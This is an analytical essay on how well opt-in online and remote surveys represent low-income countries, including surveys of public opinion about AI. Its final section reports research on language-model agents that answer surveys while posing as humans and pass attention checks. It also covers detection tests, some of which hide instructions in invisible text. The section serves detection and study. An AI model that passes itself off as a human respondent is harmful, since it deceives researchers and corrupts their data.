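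Collins, Contreras and colleagues (2024) compared survey methods in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) in *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?* They used 31 datasets from nine countries, most of them from the first two years of the pandemic. Some came from telephone surveys and some from face-to-face interviews. The online datasets were all Facebook samples, which covered Burkina Faso, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico City, Nigeria and the Philippines, with 968,431 responses in Colombia alone. The benchmarks came from official household surveys that were on average three years older, so the team used only questions whose answers the pandemic was unlikely to have changed.

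The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for the Facebook samples and for telephone surveys that called random numbers. A plus sign means the sample had too many people in that group.

| | Benchmark | Facebook, unweighted | Facebook, weighted | Random calls, unweighted | Random calls, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −16 | −6 | −5 | +3 |
| Aged 55 or over | 20% | −10 | −7 | −12 | −7 |
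| In a major city | 36% | +29 | +31 | +9 | −3 |
| No primary schooling completed | 27% | −25 | −25 | −20 | −7 |
| Primary schooling only | 33% | −30 | −30 | −9 | +7 |
| Higher education | 17% | +50 | +47 | +12 | 0 |
| Employed before the pandemic | 65% | No data | No data | +8 | +7 |

People without a secondary education are a majority in the Philippines and in every African country in the study, yet they made up at most 5 percent of any Facebook sample from those countries. Weighting corrected much of the shortage of women but almost none of the shortage of people with little schooling. The telephone samples also had far too few people with little schooling before weighting, but they included enough for weighting to roughly correct the shortage.

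The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Facebook survey. Collins and colleagues used the weights that each project had published, and they accept that better weights might have given better results. The American version of the Facebook survey weighted by little more than age and gender. If the same was true elsewhere, the weights could not directly correct for differences in schooling. Adding education would have made the weighted sample match the population's schooling, but the few respondents with little schooling would then have had to represent more than half of the population.

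The telephone surveys that used contact lists from earlier face-to-face surveys were even more accurate. They overestimated higher education by 6 points and employment by 2 points. Both kinds of telephone survey miss people without phones, so Collins and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from who agrees to answer, which suggests that a good contact list matters more than the technology.

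*Sampling for a Cross-National Survey in Six African Countries* compares two ways of recruiting through Facebook adverts with random-sample surveys. It appears to be one of three studies in Rohr's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating representation bias of different survey recruitment designs*. One approach left the choice of audience largely to Facebook's software. The other aimed adverts at demographic groups separately, as the Kenyan, Mexican and Indonesian project did. There was only minor evidence that separate adverts reduced the errors in single percentages. Estimates of education and internet use were strongly biased under both approaches, while others, such as knowledge about HIV, were less affected. Weighting had mixed results.

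The data probably came from the Africa Health Survey, which advertised on Facebook in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda in early 2023. According to *Incentives and Trust Are the Main Drivers of Recruiting Participants*, 10,588 people completed the questionnaire and another 12,344 started it but did not finish. The reward was a chance to win five gigabytes of mobile data, which is worth more to some people than to others. Facebook was banned in Uganda at the time, so anyone there who saw an advert was using software to get around the ban, which is not typical of Ugandans.

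### Does the gap close as more people go online?

The coverage formula implies that errors should shrink as the offline share falls, unless the difference between online and offline people grows. Tijdens and Steinmetz (2015), in *Is the web a promising tool for data collection in developing countries?*, found some support for this. They used data from WageIndicator, a survey project on work and pay, which had collected answers from 9,135 volunteers on its website and from random samples totaling 14,659 people interviewed face to face. The data covered ten countries in Africa, Asia and South America between 2009 and 2013.

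The face-to-face samples were closer to the actual labour force. Web respondents were younger, better educated, more often male and more often living alone. All these differences were smaller in countries with higher internet use. The data are more than a decade old, and many more people in those countries have since gone online, so the gaps may be smaller now.

The evidence from RIWI's surveys is weaker. Türkiye had the highest internet use and the most accurate employment figures, but the other countries showed no clear pattern. Panels in Argentina and Chile had too few people with little schooling, even though internet use there is also relatively high. The Latin American researchers think that companies there make little effort to recruit poorer people, even where many of them are online. A company can fix that by spending more on recruitment, but this would not add people who have no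 internet connection.

The most encouraging result for weighting comes from Nooraddini's *Leveraging Propensity Score Adjustment and Calibration Techniques to Reduce Response Bias*, presented at a 2025 conference. In October 2024, Nooraddini surveyed 6,005 members of a volunteer web panel in Brazil, Egypt, India, Germany, the Philippines and South Africa. The questionnaire included six or seven benchmarks from recent face-to-face surveys. Nooraddini used propensity weighting and then adjusted the weights to match official population totals. Where internet use was low, some weights became so large that they had to be reduced, which made the estimates more stable but added some bias.

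Nooraddini reports that the combined method reduced the errors, though some benchmarks were much harder to match than others. The comparison group included only face-to-face respondents with internet access. The result therefore suggests that weighting can help make volunteers resemble other people who are online, but it doesn't test whether they then resemble the whole country. In the invented country of the earlier sections, the online survey would match the online population exactly and still be 18 points above the national figure.

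### Where weighting helped

Weighting worked best on the traits used in the weights, provided the sample had enough people of each kind. This is almost true by definition, so it isn't strong evidence that weighting improved the other answers. Soundararajan and colleagues tested for such improvement directly. They removed one variable at a time from their weighting model, such as age or education, weighted the sample by the remaining variables, and checked whether the missing one came closer to its benchmark.

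The model's accuracy mostly did not extend to variables left out of it. In Türkiye, the average relative error was 12 percent for variables in the model and 55 percent for those left out. The figures were 32 and 57 percent in Brazil, and 43 and 46 percent in Kenya, where the included variables also fitted poorly. Indonesia's average for omitted variables was 582 percent, but that is misleading because a single category of jobs was off by more than 10,000 percent. Relative errors can become very large when the true share is tiny.

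Opinions about AI are always left out of the model, because no official figures exist to weight them to. The RIWI results therefore suggest that matching a sample to the census on age, sex and education may do little to correct its answers about AI. The telephone surveys also suggest this, since weighting corrected schooling almost completely but left employment 7 points too high. Soundararajan and colleagues describe a similar result from a later study of WageIndicator in 17 countries, where weighting reproduced the population's demographics and education but not its distribution of wages.

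Soundararajan and colleagues cite an American study from 2018 that tried several weighting methods on opt-in samples. The choice of variables mattered more than the method, and adding political variables to the demographic ones lowered errors. Samples of 8,000 interviews were no more accurate than samples of 2,000. Adding variables might also improve surveys about AI if pollsters had reliable figures on, say, how often people use a smartphone, but many countries with low internet use lack up-to-date figures of that kind.

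### From jobs and schooling to opinions

Overrepresenting a group biases an opinion estimate only if that group thinks differently from everyone else. Suppose that people with higher education are 20 points more favorable to AI than everyone else, and that the respondents in each group are typical of it. A sample whose share of highly educated people is 47 points too high, like the weighted Facebook samples, would then overstate support for AI by about 9 points (0.47 × 20). If the gap between employed people and everyone else were also 20 points, a sample with 7 points too many employed people would overstate support by only 1.4 points.

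This probably explains why the African surveys did better on HIV knowledge than on internet use. For AI, the figures on use are the most likely to be wrong, because using a chatbot requires internet access, and that is where the volunteers differed most from the population. Views on whether governments should regulate AI may depend less on schooling and internet access, and estimates of them would then be less biased. But a sample that matches the population on schooling can still misestimate opinions, as the Australian panels misestimated health.

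Some of the studies compared opinions, with mixed results. In Mexico, 44 percent of Facebook respondents, after weighting, gave protecting the environment priority over economic growth, compared with 20 percent in a respected face-to-face survey from 2019. In Indonesia, the Dynata respondents were more worried about climate change than the Facebook respondents and more likely to know that humans cause it. The researchers attribute these differences largely to schooling, since the Facebook sample was better educated than the benchmark sample in Mexico but less educated than the Dynata sample in Indonesia. Two online samples of the same country can therefore give different results on an opinion question, and there is no census figure to show which is more accurate.

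Soundararajan and colleagues describe a more favorable result from a 2015 American study, which asked online volunteers 49 questions about their attitudes and adjusted the answers with a model like those pollsters use for MRP. The results typically differed from those of high-quality random surveys by 7.4 points, which the researchers considered comparable to the differences among the random surveys. On that view, an error of about 7 points may be normal for any survey of attitudes. That would not explain the 24-point gap in Mexico, and the study was done in the United States, where few people are offline.

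Face-to-face surveys can mismeasure opinions, too. In one conducted in Indonesia in 2019, a few months after a disputed election, only 1 percent of respondents said they supported the losing candidate's party, though the candidate had won 44 percent of the vote. In the Facebook sample the figure was 16 percent, still low but much more believable, perhaps because people were less afraid to say so online than to an interviewer. The Facebook samples in Kenya and Indonesia were also closer to the official turnout figures. So when online and face-to-face surveys disagree about an opinion, some of the difference may come from errors in the interviews.

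## AI questions asked online and face to face

In 2025, Ipsos and Pew Research Center each asked people how familiar they were with AI, and 17 countries were in both surveys. Ipsos, working for Google, surveyed online volunteers in September and October, except in the United States, where it used a random panel. Pew interviewed random samples between January and June, face to face in six of the 17 countries.

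In those six countries, the results of the two surveys differ widely. Ipsos found that 5 percent of Nigerians and 6 percent of Indians felt they knew nothing at all about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the report on Pew's survey, found that 32 percent of Nigerians and 35 percent of Indians had heard or read nothing about it. Another 19 percent of Indians gave no answer.

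| Country | Know nothing about AI, online (Ipsos) | Heard nothing about AI (Pew) | No answer (Pew) | How Pew interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6% | 35% | 19% | Face to face |
| Nigeria | 5% | 32% | 6% | Face to face |
| South Africa | 10% | 34% | 6% | Face to face |
| Mexico | 7% | 27% | 1% | Face to face |
| Brazil | 11% | 30% | 1% | Face to face |
| Argentina | 12% | 28% | 0% | Face to face |
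| South Korea | 7% | 21% | 1% | Telephone |
| Germany | 18% | 4% | 0% | Telephone |
| France | 27% | 8% | 0% | Telephone |
| United States | 18% | 5% | 0% | Random panel, mostly online |

In the United States, France and Germany the difference is reversed, and more people claimed ignorance in the Ipsos survey. In the seven countries that both surveys covered but the table omits, the Ipsos figure ranged from 1 point below Pew's (Italy) to 10 points above it (Japan). Across all 17 countries, the two sets of figures have a correlation of about −0.6. If both surveys had measured the same thing in the same kinds of people, the correlation would be strongly positive.

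The same reversal appears in how familiar people say they are with AI. In Pew's survey, Japan had the highest share of people who had heard a lot about AI, 53 percent, and India had the second lowest, 14 percent. In the Ipsos survey, India had the highest share who felt they knew a lot about AI, 39 percent, and Japan had the lowest, 4 percent.

### Wording, dates and interviewers

Pew described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and asked whether people had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing about it. Ipsos asked how much people felt they knew about AI tools and applications. Someone can hear about AI every day and still feel they know nothing about it, so the same people should answer "nothing" more often to the Ipsos question than to Pew's.

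In the United States, both organisations used random panels rather than opt-in volunteers, and their results still differed by 13 points. This gives an idea of how much the wording matters. The differences in France (19 points) and Germany (14 points) are similar, so wording could account for most of them.

A person who has heard nothing about AI can hardly know anything about it, so in any one population, the share who know nothing should be at least as large as the share who have heard nothing. In India, however, the share who said online that they knew nothing was 29 points lower than the share who said face to face that they had heard nothing. In the other five face-to-face countries, it was 16 to 27 points lower. Some of the gap may come from how people answer, since people in some countries may be readier than others to say they know about a subject, but that would have to outweigh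 a wording effect that probably pushes the other way.

The difference in survey dates matters less. Ipsos did its fieldwork five to nine months after Pew's face-to-face interviews, and more people will have heard of AI in the meantime. But for that to explain the Indian figures, about four in five of the Indians who had heard nothing about AI would have had to learn about it in those months.

The interviewer's effect is harder to judge. People may be embarrassed to admit ignorance to a stranger, in which case Pew's figures are too low and the real difference is larger. Others may say "nothing" to end the interview sooner.

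### How much of the gap comes from people offline

Some of the difference must come from people who have no internet access, and for some countries the most they could contribute can be calculated. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Microsoft research team, estimates AI use as a share of all working-age people and as a share of those online. Dividing the first by the second gives the ITU internet figure used in the paper, which is about 85 percent for Brazil, 71 percent for India and 39 percent for Nigeria. These figures are for whole populations, so the shares of adults online will differ somewhat.

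Suppose that no offline Brazilian had heard of AI. Offline people would then account for 15 of the 30 percent who had heard nothing, and the other 15 percent would be online, which is about 18 percent of online Brazilians. Only 11 percent of the Ipsos volunteers knew nothing about AI, so missing offline people can't explain the whole difference in Brazil, even in this extreme case.

By the same calculation, at least 20 percent of people online in Argentina were unaware of AI, while the Ipsos figure was 12 percent. The minimum was 14 percent in South Africa (Ipsos found 10), 11 percent in Mexico (7) and 8 percent in India (6). The shortfalls in the last three countries are small, but the calculation assumes that nobody offline has heard of AI, for instance on the radio or from their children. If some have, more people online must be unaware, and the shortfalls are larger.

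About 61 percent of people in Nigeria are offline, nearly twice the share who had heard nothing about AI. Coverage error alone could explain the gap there, although no evidence shows that it does.

Results from South Korea suggest that a gap can appear without poor internet coverage. About 98 percent of South Koreans are online, and Pew interviewed random samples there by telephone, yet the online figure was 14 points lower than Pew's. Age may be part of the reason. According to Poushter and colleagues, 52 percent of South Koreans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over, so a panel with too few older people would look much better informed than the population. Age quotas should prevent that, unless the older people who join panels are unusually interested in technology. AI use was also growing quickly in South Korea in 2025, so the months between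 the surveys matter more there than elsewhere.

The contrast is greater in Indonesia. In the online AI Monitor of spring 2026, 89 percent of Indonesian respondents said they had a good understanding of AI, the highest share among the 32 countries in Ipsos (2026), and 7 percent disagreed. A year earlier, 43 percent of the Indonesians Pew interviewed face to face had heard nothing about AI, and only 54 percent had heard a lot or a little. Even if all 54 percent understood AI well, the online figure would still be 35 points higher.

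Respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them, which may raise the Ipsos figure. Awareness will have risen in the year between the two surveys, but Stanford HAI reports that self-described understanding of AI in the AI Monitor has stayed fairly steady since 2022. Claimed understanding also bears little relation to use. In New Zealand, where nearly everyone is online, 72 percent claimed a good understanding, according to that country's edition of Ipsos (2026). Misra and colleagues estimate that 38 percent of working-age New Zealanders were using AI in 2025, compared with 12 percent of Indonesians.

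### People who are online almost constantly

Even a panel that includes every kind of person with internet access may include them in the wrong proportions. People who use the internet all day see more adverts for panels and have more time online to answer questionnaires. This matters for AI because, in all 25 countries in Pew's survey, people who said they were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68 percent of them had, compared with 26 percent of others.

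Near-constant internet users were also more likely to be mainly excited about AI in daily life, and in many countries people who were online less often were more likely to be mainly concerned. The gap was especially large in Greece, where 20 percent of near-constant users were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent of less frequent users.

The national results allow an estimate of how much a surplus of heavy internet users would distort a survey. In Greece, 47 percent of adults were mainly concerned. If the two groups cover everyone, near-constant users make up about one in six Greek adults. An online panel in which they made up half would find 36 percent mainly concerned, 11 points too low. By the same calculation, near-constant users make up about one in five Polish adults. A panel in which they made up half would find that 47 percent of Poles had heard a lot about AI, when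 the true figure was 34 percent.

Weighting by age would correct part of this distortion, because heavy internet users are presumably younger on average. Among Greeks under 35, 18 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 59 percent of those aged 50 and over. Poushter and colleagues do not separate the effect of internet use from that of age, so it is unclear how much of the distortion would remain after weighting by age. Pollsters can also weight by internet use if they have a reliable benchmark, as Pew does in the United States with figures from its own reference survey of the public. Ipsos did not weight its opt-in samples in the Google survey by internet use.

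Within countries, people who have heard more about AI are often more enthusiastic about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. A survey of well-informed volunteers is therefore likely to overstate enthusiasm in their country. The pattern does not hold between countries. Americans were among the best informed and the most concerned in Pew's survey, while South Koreans had heard much less and were the least concerned. It does not follow, then, that a country will warm to AI as its people learn more.

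If volunteers resemble heavy internet users, opt-in surveys should find more excitement about AI than random samples of the same country, and they do in the 17 countries that Pew and Ipsos both surveyed. The results need some adjustment before they can be compared, because Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, whereas Ipsos offered four answers that each leaned one way or the other. After excluding Pew respondents who chose the middle answer or gave none, 45 percent of Nigerians were mainly excited, compared with 80 percent in the Ipsos survey.

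Much of that gap is due to wording. In the United States, where both samples were random, the same adjustment gives 17 percent for Pew and 33 percent for Ipsos, a gap of 16 points. The average gap was 17 points in the 11 countries where Pew did not interview face to face and 34 points in the six where it did. The groups overlap, since the gap was 31 points in Italy, which is in the first group, and 23 in India, which is in the second. The larger average gap in the face-to-face countries is what one would expect if online volunteers were less typical of the population where more people are offline. It could also come from the interviewers' presence.

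### Reported use and estimated use

AI use is easier to check than opinion because software leaves records. Gillespie and colleagues' Melbourne study of late 2024 found that 66 percent of respondents used AI with some regularity. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population uses generative AI. The estimate for the first half of 2025, closer to the Melbourne fieldwork, was 15.1 percent. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives a figure of 18.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

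Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send back if their users allow it, rather than by asking people. It then scales the data up to the population aged 15 to 64. Misra and colleagues describe the calculation.

1. Count the people in each country who use their computer for at least 90 minutes a month, and find what share of them visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek.
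2. Where few users allow data sharing, blend the country's figure with the global average. If users there opt in at half the average rate, the country's own data counts for half.
3. Estimate how many computers and tablets there are per working-age person, and convert this into a device factor that ranges from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices to 1 in well-equipped countries. Multiply the AI share by this factor.
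4. Estimate use on phones by multiplying the computer figure by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.
5. Add the two figures and subtract their product, which is the number of people who would use AI on both kinds of device if the two habits were unrelated.

If 20 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI services, the device factor is 0.5, and mobile and desktop traffic are equal, then 10 percent of people would use AI on a computer and 10 percent on a phone. Subtracting the 1 percent who would do both leaves 19 percent who would use AI.

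Much of the difference between 66 and 17.8 percent comes from what the two figures measure. The Melbourne figure averages the answers of online volunteers and weights countries equally regardless of size, while Microsoft's covers everyone of working age, including people who are offline. The Melbourne study also asked about AI broadly, not just chatbots and image generators. Its respondents reported their own use, while Microsoft infers use from other people's computers. In early 2026, only the United Arab Emirates was above 66 percent on Microsoft's measure.

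The Google survey allows a closer comparison, because Ipsos asked specifically about generative AI in the past 12 months. The estimates from Misra and colleagues cover late 2024 to mid-2025.

| Country | Said they had used generative AI (Ipsos) | Estimated use, all aged 15–64 (Misra and colleagues) | Estimated use, people online (Misra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 71% | 59% | 61% |
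| France | 51% | 41% | 45% |
| United States | 40% | 26% | 28% |
| Mexico | 66% | 17% | 20% |
| South Africa | 70% | 19% | 25% |
| Brazil | 74% | 16% | 18% |
| India | 83% | 14% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 84% | 9% | 22% |

In the United States, where the respondents were a random sample, reported use was about one and a half times Microsoft's estimate. The different definitions could plausibly explain this gap, since a person who tried ChatGPT once in the past year counts in the survey but may not appear in Microsoft's data. Reported use was nearly four times the estimate in South Africa, almost six times in India and more than nine times in Nigeria. Use grew too slowly between the two periods to explain much of these gaps. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that Microsoft's estimate for South Africa was 21.1 percent in the second half of 2025.

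Restricting the estimates to internet users closes only a small part of the gap. The remaining explanations are that volunteers use AI much more than other internet users, that they overstate their use, or that Microsoft underestimates AI use. Overstatement is plausible, since Pew's American test found that some opt-in respondents tick "yes" whatever the question. Underestimation is also plausible, especially in countries where most people go online by phone. Misra and colleagues assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their other web traffic, and acknowledge that this is difficult to validate.

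The Nigerian estimate is particularly weak. Microsoft had too little data from Nigeria and gave it a regional average, which is why Ghana, Togo and Niger also have exactly 8.71 percent. The same practice leads to an estimate that 66 percent of people online in Uganda use AI, more than in Singapore. That figure isn't credible, because it comes from dividing a regional average by Uganda's low rate of internet use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also less certain.

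About 39 percent of Nigerians are online, so the national share who use generative AI can hardly be much above 39 percent. If 84 percent of everyone online used it, as in the Ipsos sample, the national figure would be about 33 percent. The Melbourne team's 92 percent for Nigeria can hardly be a national figure either.

Two independent kinds of evidence suggest that familiarity with AI is higher in richer countries. In Pew's survey, a country's income per person had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. Income per person had a correlation of 0.83 with Microsoft's estimates of AI use, partly because Microsoft multiplies use by access to computers. Opt-in surveys give the opposite ranking, with the highest reported use in countries such as Nigeria and India.

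Opt-in panels may be right that internet users in poorer countries are at least as keen on AI as those in richer ones. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access for which Misra and colleagues had enough data, an average of 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. But that 3-point difference is much smaller than the gap between 84 percent in Nigeria and 40 percent in the United States.

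### Opinions about something people have not heard of

A random sample includes people whom opt-in online panels miss, but many of them have never heard of AI. Pew asked for their opinions too, and most gave one. In Kenya, 49 percent of adults had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10 percent gave no answer when asked whether its increased use in daily life made them feel excited or concerned. Even if all of that 10 percent had heard nothing, at least 39 percent of adults expressed a feeling about AI without having heard of it before the interview. The corresponding minimum was 38 percent in Indonesia and 25 percent in Brazil.

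About 26 percent of Indians did not say how AI made them feel, compared with 20 percent of people in both Nigeria and Turkey. Non-answers affect comparisons between countries. Counting them makes India look more relaxed about AI. Of all respondents there, 19 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 26 percent of those who answered. Poushter and colleagues also note that in several countries, older people, those with less education and those who go online less were less likely to answer some of the questions.

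Survey researchers call answers of this kind "non-attitudes", which are opinions that people produce because someone asked. Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew's interviewers described it in one sentence as a technology that learns tasks humans usually do. A farmer who says this is worrying may still be expressing a settled view of machines that replace people, or of change in general. But the answer isn't an opinion of chatbots, and another description might have produced a different answer.

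The problem is clearer in questions about regulation. In India, 89 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 71 percent had a lot of trust, but only 46 percent had heard even a little about AI. So at least 43 percent trusted their country to regulate AI without saying they had heard of it. Their answers probably reflect confidence in the Indian state. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI, which fits this reading.

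Defenders of opt-in panels can argue that if only 5 percent of Nigerian volunteers know nothing about AI, nearly all the rest have something in mind when they say it excites them. Their answers may then be better evidence of what informed Nigerians think than face-to-face interviews are of what all Nigerians think. This is a good argument for a company that wants to know about its potential customers, but it does not support a claim about the whole country. It also depends on the volunteers being as well informed as they say.

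Ipsos asked what effect AI was having on different parts of life, and offered "don't know" as an answer. On how diseases are diagnosed and treated, 29 percent of Americans chose "don't know", compared with 5 percent of Indians and 7 percent of Nigerians. On the way people work, the figures were 18, 4 and 2 percent respectively. In Pew's survey, Americans were instead the least likely of the three to leave the question about their feelings unanswered, and only 1 percent did so. Ipsos's volunteers in India and Nigeria may be surer than Americans of AI's effects on medicine, or they may be people who dislike ticking "don't know" in a paid survey.

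Pollsters could avoid some of this confusion by publishing three figures for each country: the share of people who have heard of AI, the opinions of those people, and the reactions of everyone else to a stated description of it. Researchers could then compare online and face-to-face surveys on the opinions of people who have heard of AI, where the two are most likely to measure the same thing. An opt-in survey would still need another source for the share who have heard of AI, because it is least likely to reach people who have not.

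The difficulty is greater for questions about more capable AI, where answers depend heavily on wording even among people who use chatbots. In Indonesia and Kenya, 43 and 49 percent of adults, respectively, had heard nothing about AI. Even in a carefully chosen household sample, nearly half the respondents there would have to rely on the questionnaire's description alone.

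## False and automated respondents

Coverage error and self-selection arise because people are missing from a sample, but a survey can also be wrong because it includes false or automated answers. Weighting can't remove these answers. Some people give a false age, job or country to qualify for a paid questionnaire. Some suppliers have paid people to invent answers, and software can now complete a questionnaire without a person.

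### Paying people to invent answers

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged eight people with conspiring to bill clients $10 million for fabricated survey data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*. The scheme ran through two American market research firms, Op4G and its offshoot Slice. Both had panels of real members, but from 2014 managers at Op4G also paid employees, friends and relatives, whom they called "ants", to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary respondents.

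The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) sets out the facts that Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both firms, accepted in pleading guilty. Each ant had an ID number and a spreadsheet page of unique links for taking the same survey repeatedly. Clients often threw out questionnaires that were finished too quickly or kept coming from one internet address, so the managers told the ants how long to stay on a survey, how to answer the screening questions and how to hide their location. In March 2020, Stoudt emailed the group about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis that paid $6 for about five minutes and had 10,000 places to fill. The ants lived across the United States and in countries including Serbia, India and Brazil.

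The managers sometimes mixed invented answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs". Such work helped generate about 90 percent of the firms' revenue over six years, though this doesn't mean 90 percent of the answers were false.

Investigators allege at least 64 victims, including Google and several universities, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026). Most of the two firms' clients were companies doing ordinary market research, and no published evidence ties the scheme to surveys about AI. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that one journal retracted a study of young adults with cancer. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, discarded a dataset on mindfulness and collected it again after an FBI agent said there was no way to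 tell how much of the original was fake. The main findings held and the numbers changed only slightly, but Victorson could not have known that without repeating the survey. Clients' checks failed to stop the scheme for years, and it ended because a new chief operating officer at Op4G reported it.

### The withdrawn churchgoing survey

The second case involves YouGov, which also runs international polls about AI. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on YouGov surveys. Premier Christian News reported that it put monthly churchgoing among adults in England and Wales at 12 percent in 2024, up from 8 percent in 2018, and at 16 percent among people aged 18 to 24, up from 4 percent. The charity said both samples had a 1 percent margin of error at 99 percent confidence and were "highly reliable", according to Humanists UK's *Religious revival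 claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025).

The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, found no such revival. Pew Research Center reports that 6 percent of the survey's respondents aged 18 to 34 were Christian churchgoers in 2024, down from 8 percent in 2018. The Bible Society retracted its report in March 2026, after YouGov acknowledged that the data were flawed.

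YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* attributes "a few points" of the main result to fraudulent respondents. Staff had not properly applied some of the company's anti-fraud measures. These were meant to exclude people who were outside Britain, tried to answer more than once, or answered carelessly, the Bible Society said in The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*. YouGov's researchers had rechecked the data when the survey first attracted attention and found nothing wrong. The Bible Society had also asked about the methods but had no access to the fraud-detection tools.

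YouGov's explanation of why this survey did so badly applies more widely. The sample had quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, so it needed young people from small ethnic groups. Few genuine panel members fit that description, but fraudsters claim to fit it because they expect more surveys and rewards. False accounts therefore make up a larger share of the groups whose quotas are hardest to fill.

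### How far a small false share moves a percentage

Suppose that a share *s* of a survey's answers is false. Write *B* for the percentage of false respondents who say yes to a question, and *T* for the percentage of genuine ones who do. Then:

error = *s* × (*B* − *T*)

The formula has the same form as the one for coverage error. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Sulik suggests a value of 5 to 10 percent for *s*, depending on the platform. The table shows how those shares affect the results of four questions, first if false respondents tick yes or no at random and then if they always tick yes.

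| Genuine respondents who say yes | 5% false, half say yes | 10% false, half say yes | 5% false, all say yes | 10% false, all say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 55% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 59.5% |

The last row is the AI Monitor's average for people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. It hardly changes if false respondents answer at random, and changes by less than 5 points in the worst column. The first row could represent an extreme view, such as wanting an AI system to run the government. Even in the mildest column, measured support for that view is more than three times the true level. About 2.5 of the 3.5 percent who say yes are false respondents, so an analysis of the age or politics of these "supporters" would mostly describe people who don't hold the view.

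People who answer surveys for money have a reason to always tick yes, since a yes to a screening question often lets them into the paid part. The practice may explain some notorious results. Langer quotes a post to AAPOR's mailing list about discredited findings from online surveys, including that Americans were drinking bleach and that one in five young adults thought the Holocaust was a myth. Langer also describes a survey of Orthodox Christians, a small group in the United States, in which 34 percent of those who called themselves Romanian Orthodox also said they were Black or Hispanic.

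The same arithmetic could explain the churchgoing figures. If true attendance had stayed at 8 percent and half of the false respondents claimed to go to church, a false share of about 10 percent would have produced the reported 12 percent. Under the same assumptions, the rise from 4 to 16 percent among people aged 18 to 24 would have required a false share of about 26 percent. YouGov has not published the actual shares, so these figures are only illustrations.

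### Software that answers surveys

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that uses a language model to answer surveys by itself. It gave coherent answers and passed Westwood's attention checks and tests for detecting AI. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes his conclusion that polling needs technology to verify that respondents are real people. The experiment did not measure how many such agents are answering surveys.

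Westwood and Samuel Frederick then looked for AI answers on Prolific, using typing speed and pasting as signs. They found a net rate of 4.4 percent and, according to Langer, called it "a lower bound on true AI prevalence". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the rate is more likely too high, because Westwood and Frederick apparently did not first apply the usual measures against AI-written answers. They add that the two published neither the questionnaire nor the analysis. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

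Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a more careful test on seven platforms.

1. They wrote a survey containing 12 tests for AI and gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew these respondents were human.
2. They had three commercial AI agents take the same survey.
3. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2 percent of the people failed but more than 40 percent of the agents did. One measured typing rhythm. Others hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people can't see.
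4. They gave the survey to people on the seven platforms and counted everyone who failed any of the five tests.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
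| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small. Prolific's 6 percent represents 12 people, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 3 and 10 percent. Failing also doesn't prove that a respondent is a machine, since a real person who looks up answers or pastes text may fail too. The platforms did not include Ipsos, YouGov or Dynata, which supplied respondents for the largest opt-in surveys about AI.

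The tests also never caught an agent that Zhang and colleagues commissioned from an expert who knew all of them. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That makes fraud unprofitable for now. But the 2020 psoriasis survey offered $6, so fraud is already close to profitable on surveys of rare groups, and it will become profitable if agents get much cheaper.

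Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent of those from any other platform. The flagged answers were poor, more like those of scripted bots than those of the AI agents that the team ran through the survey, which did better than people on most measures.

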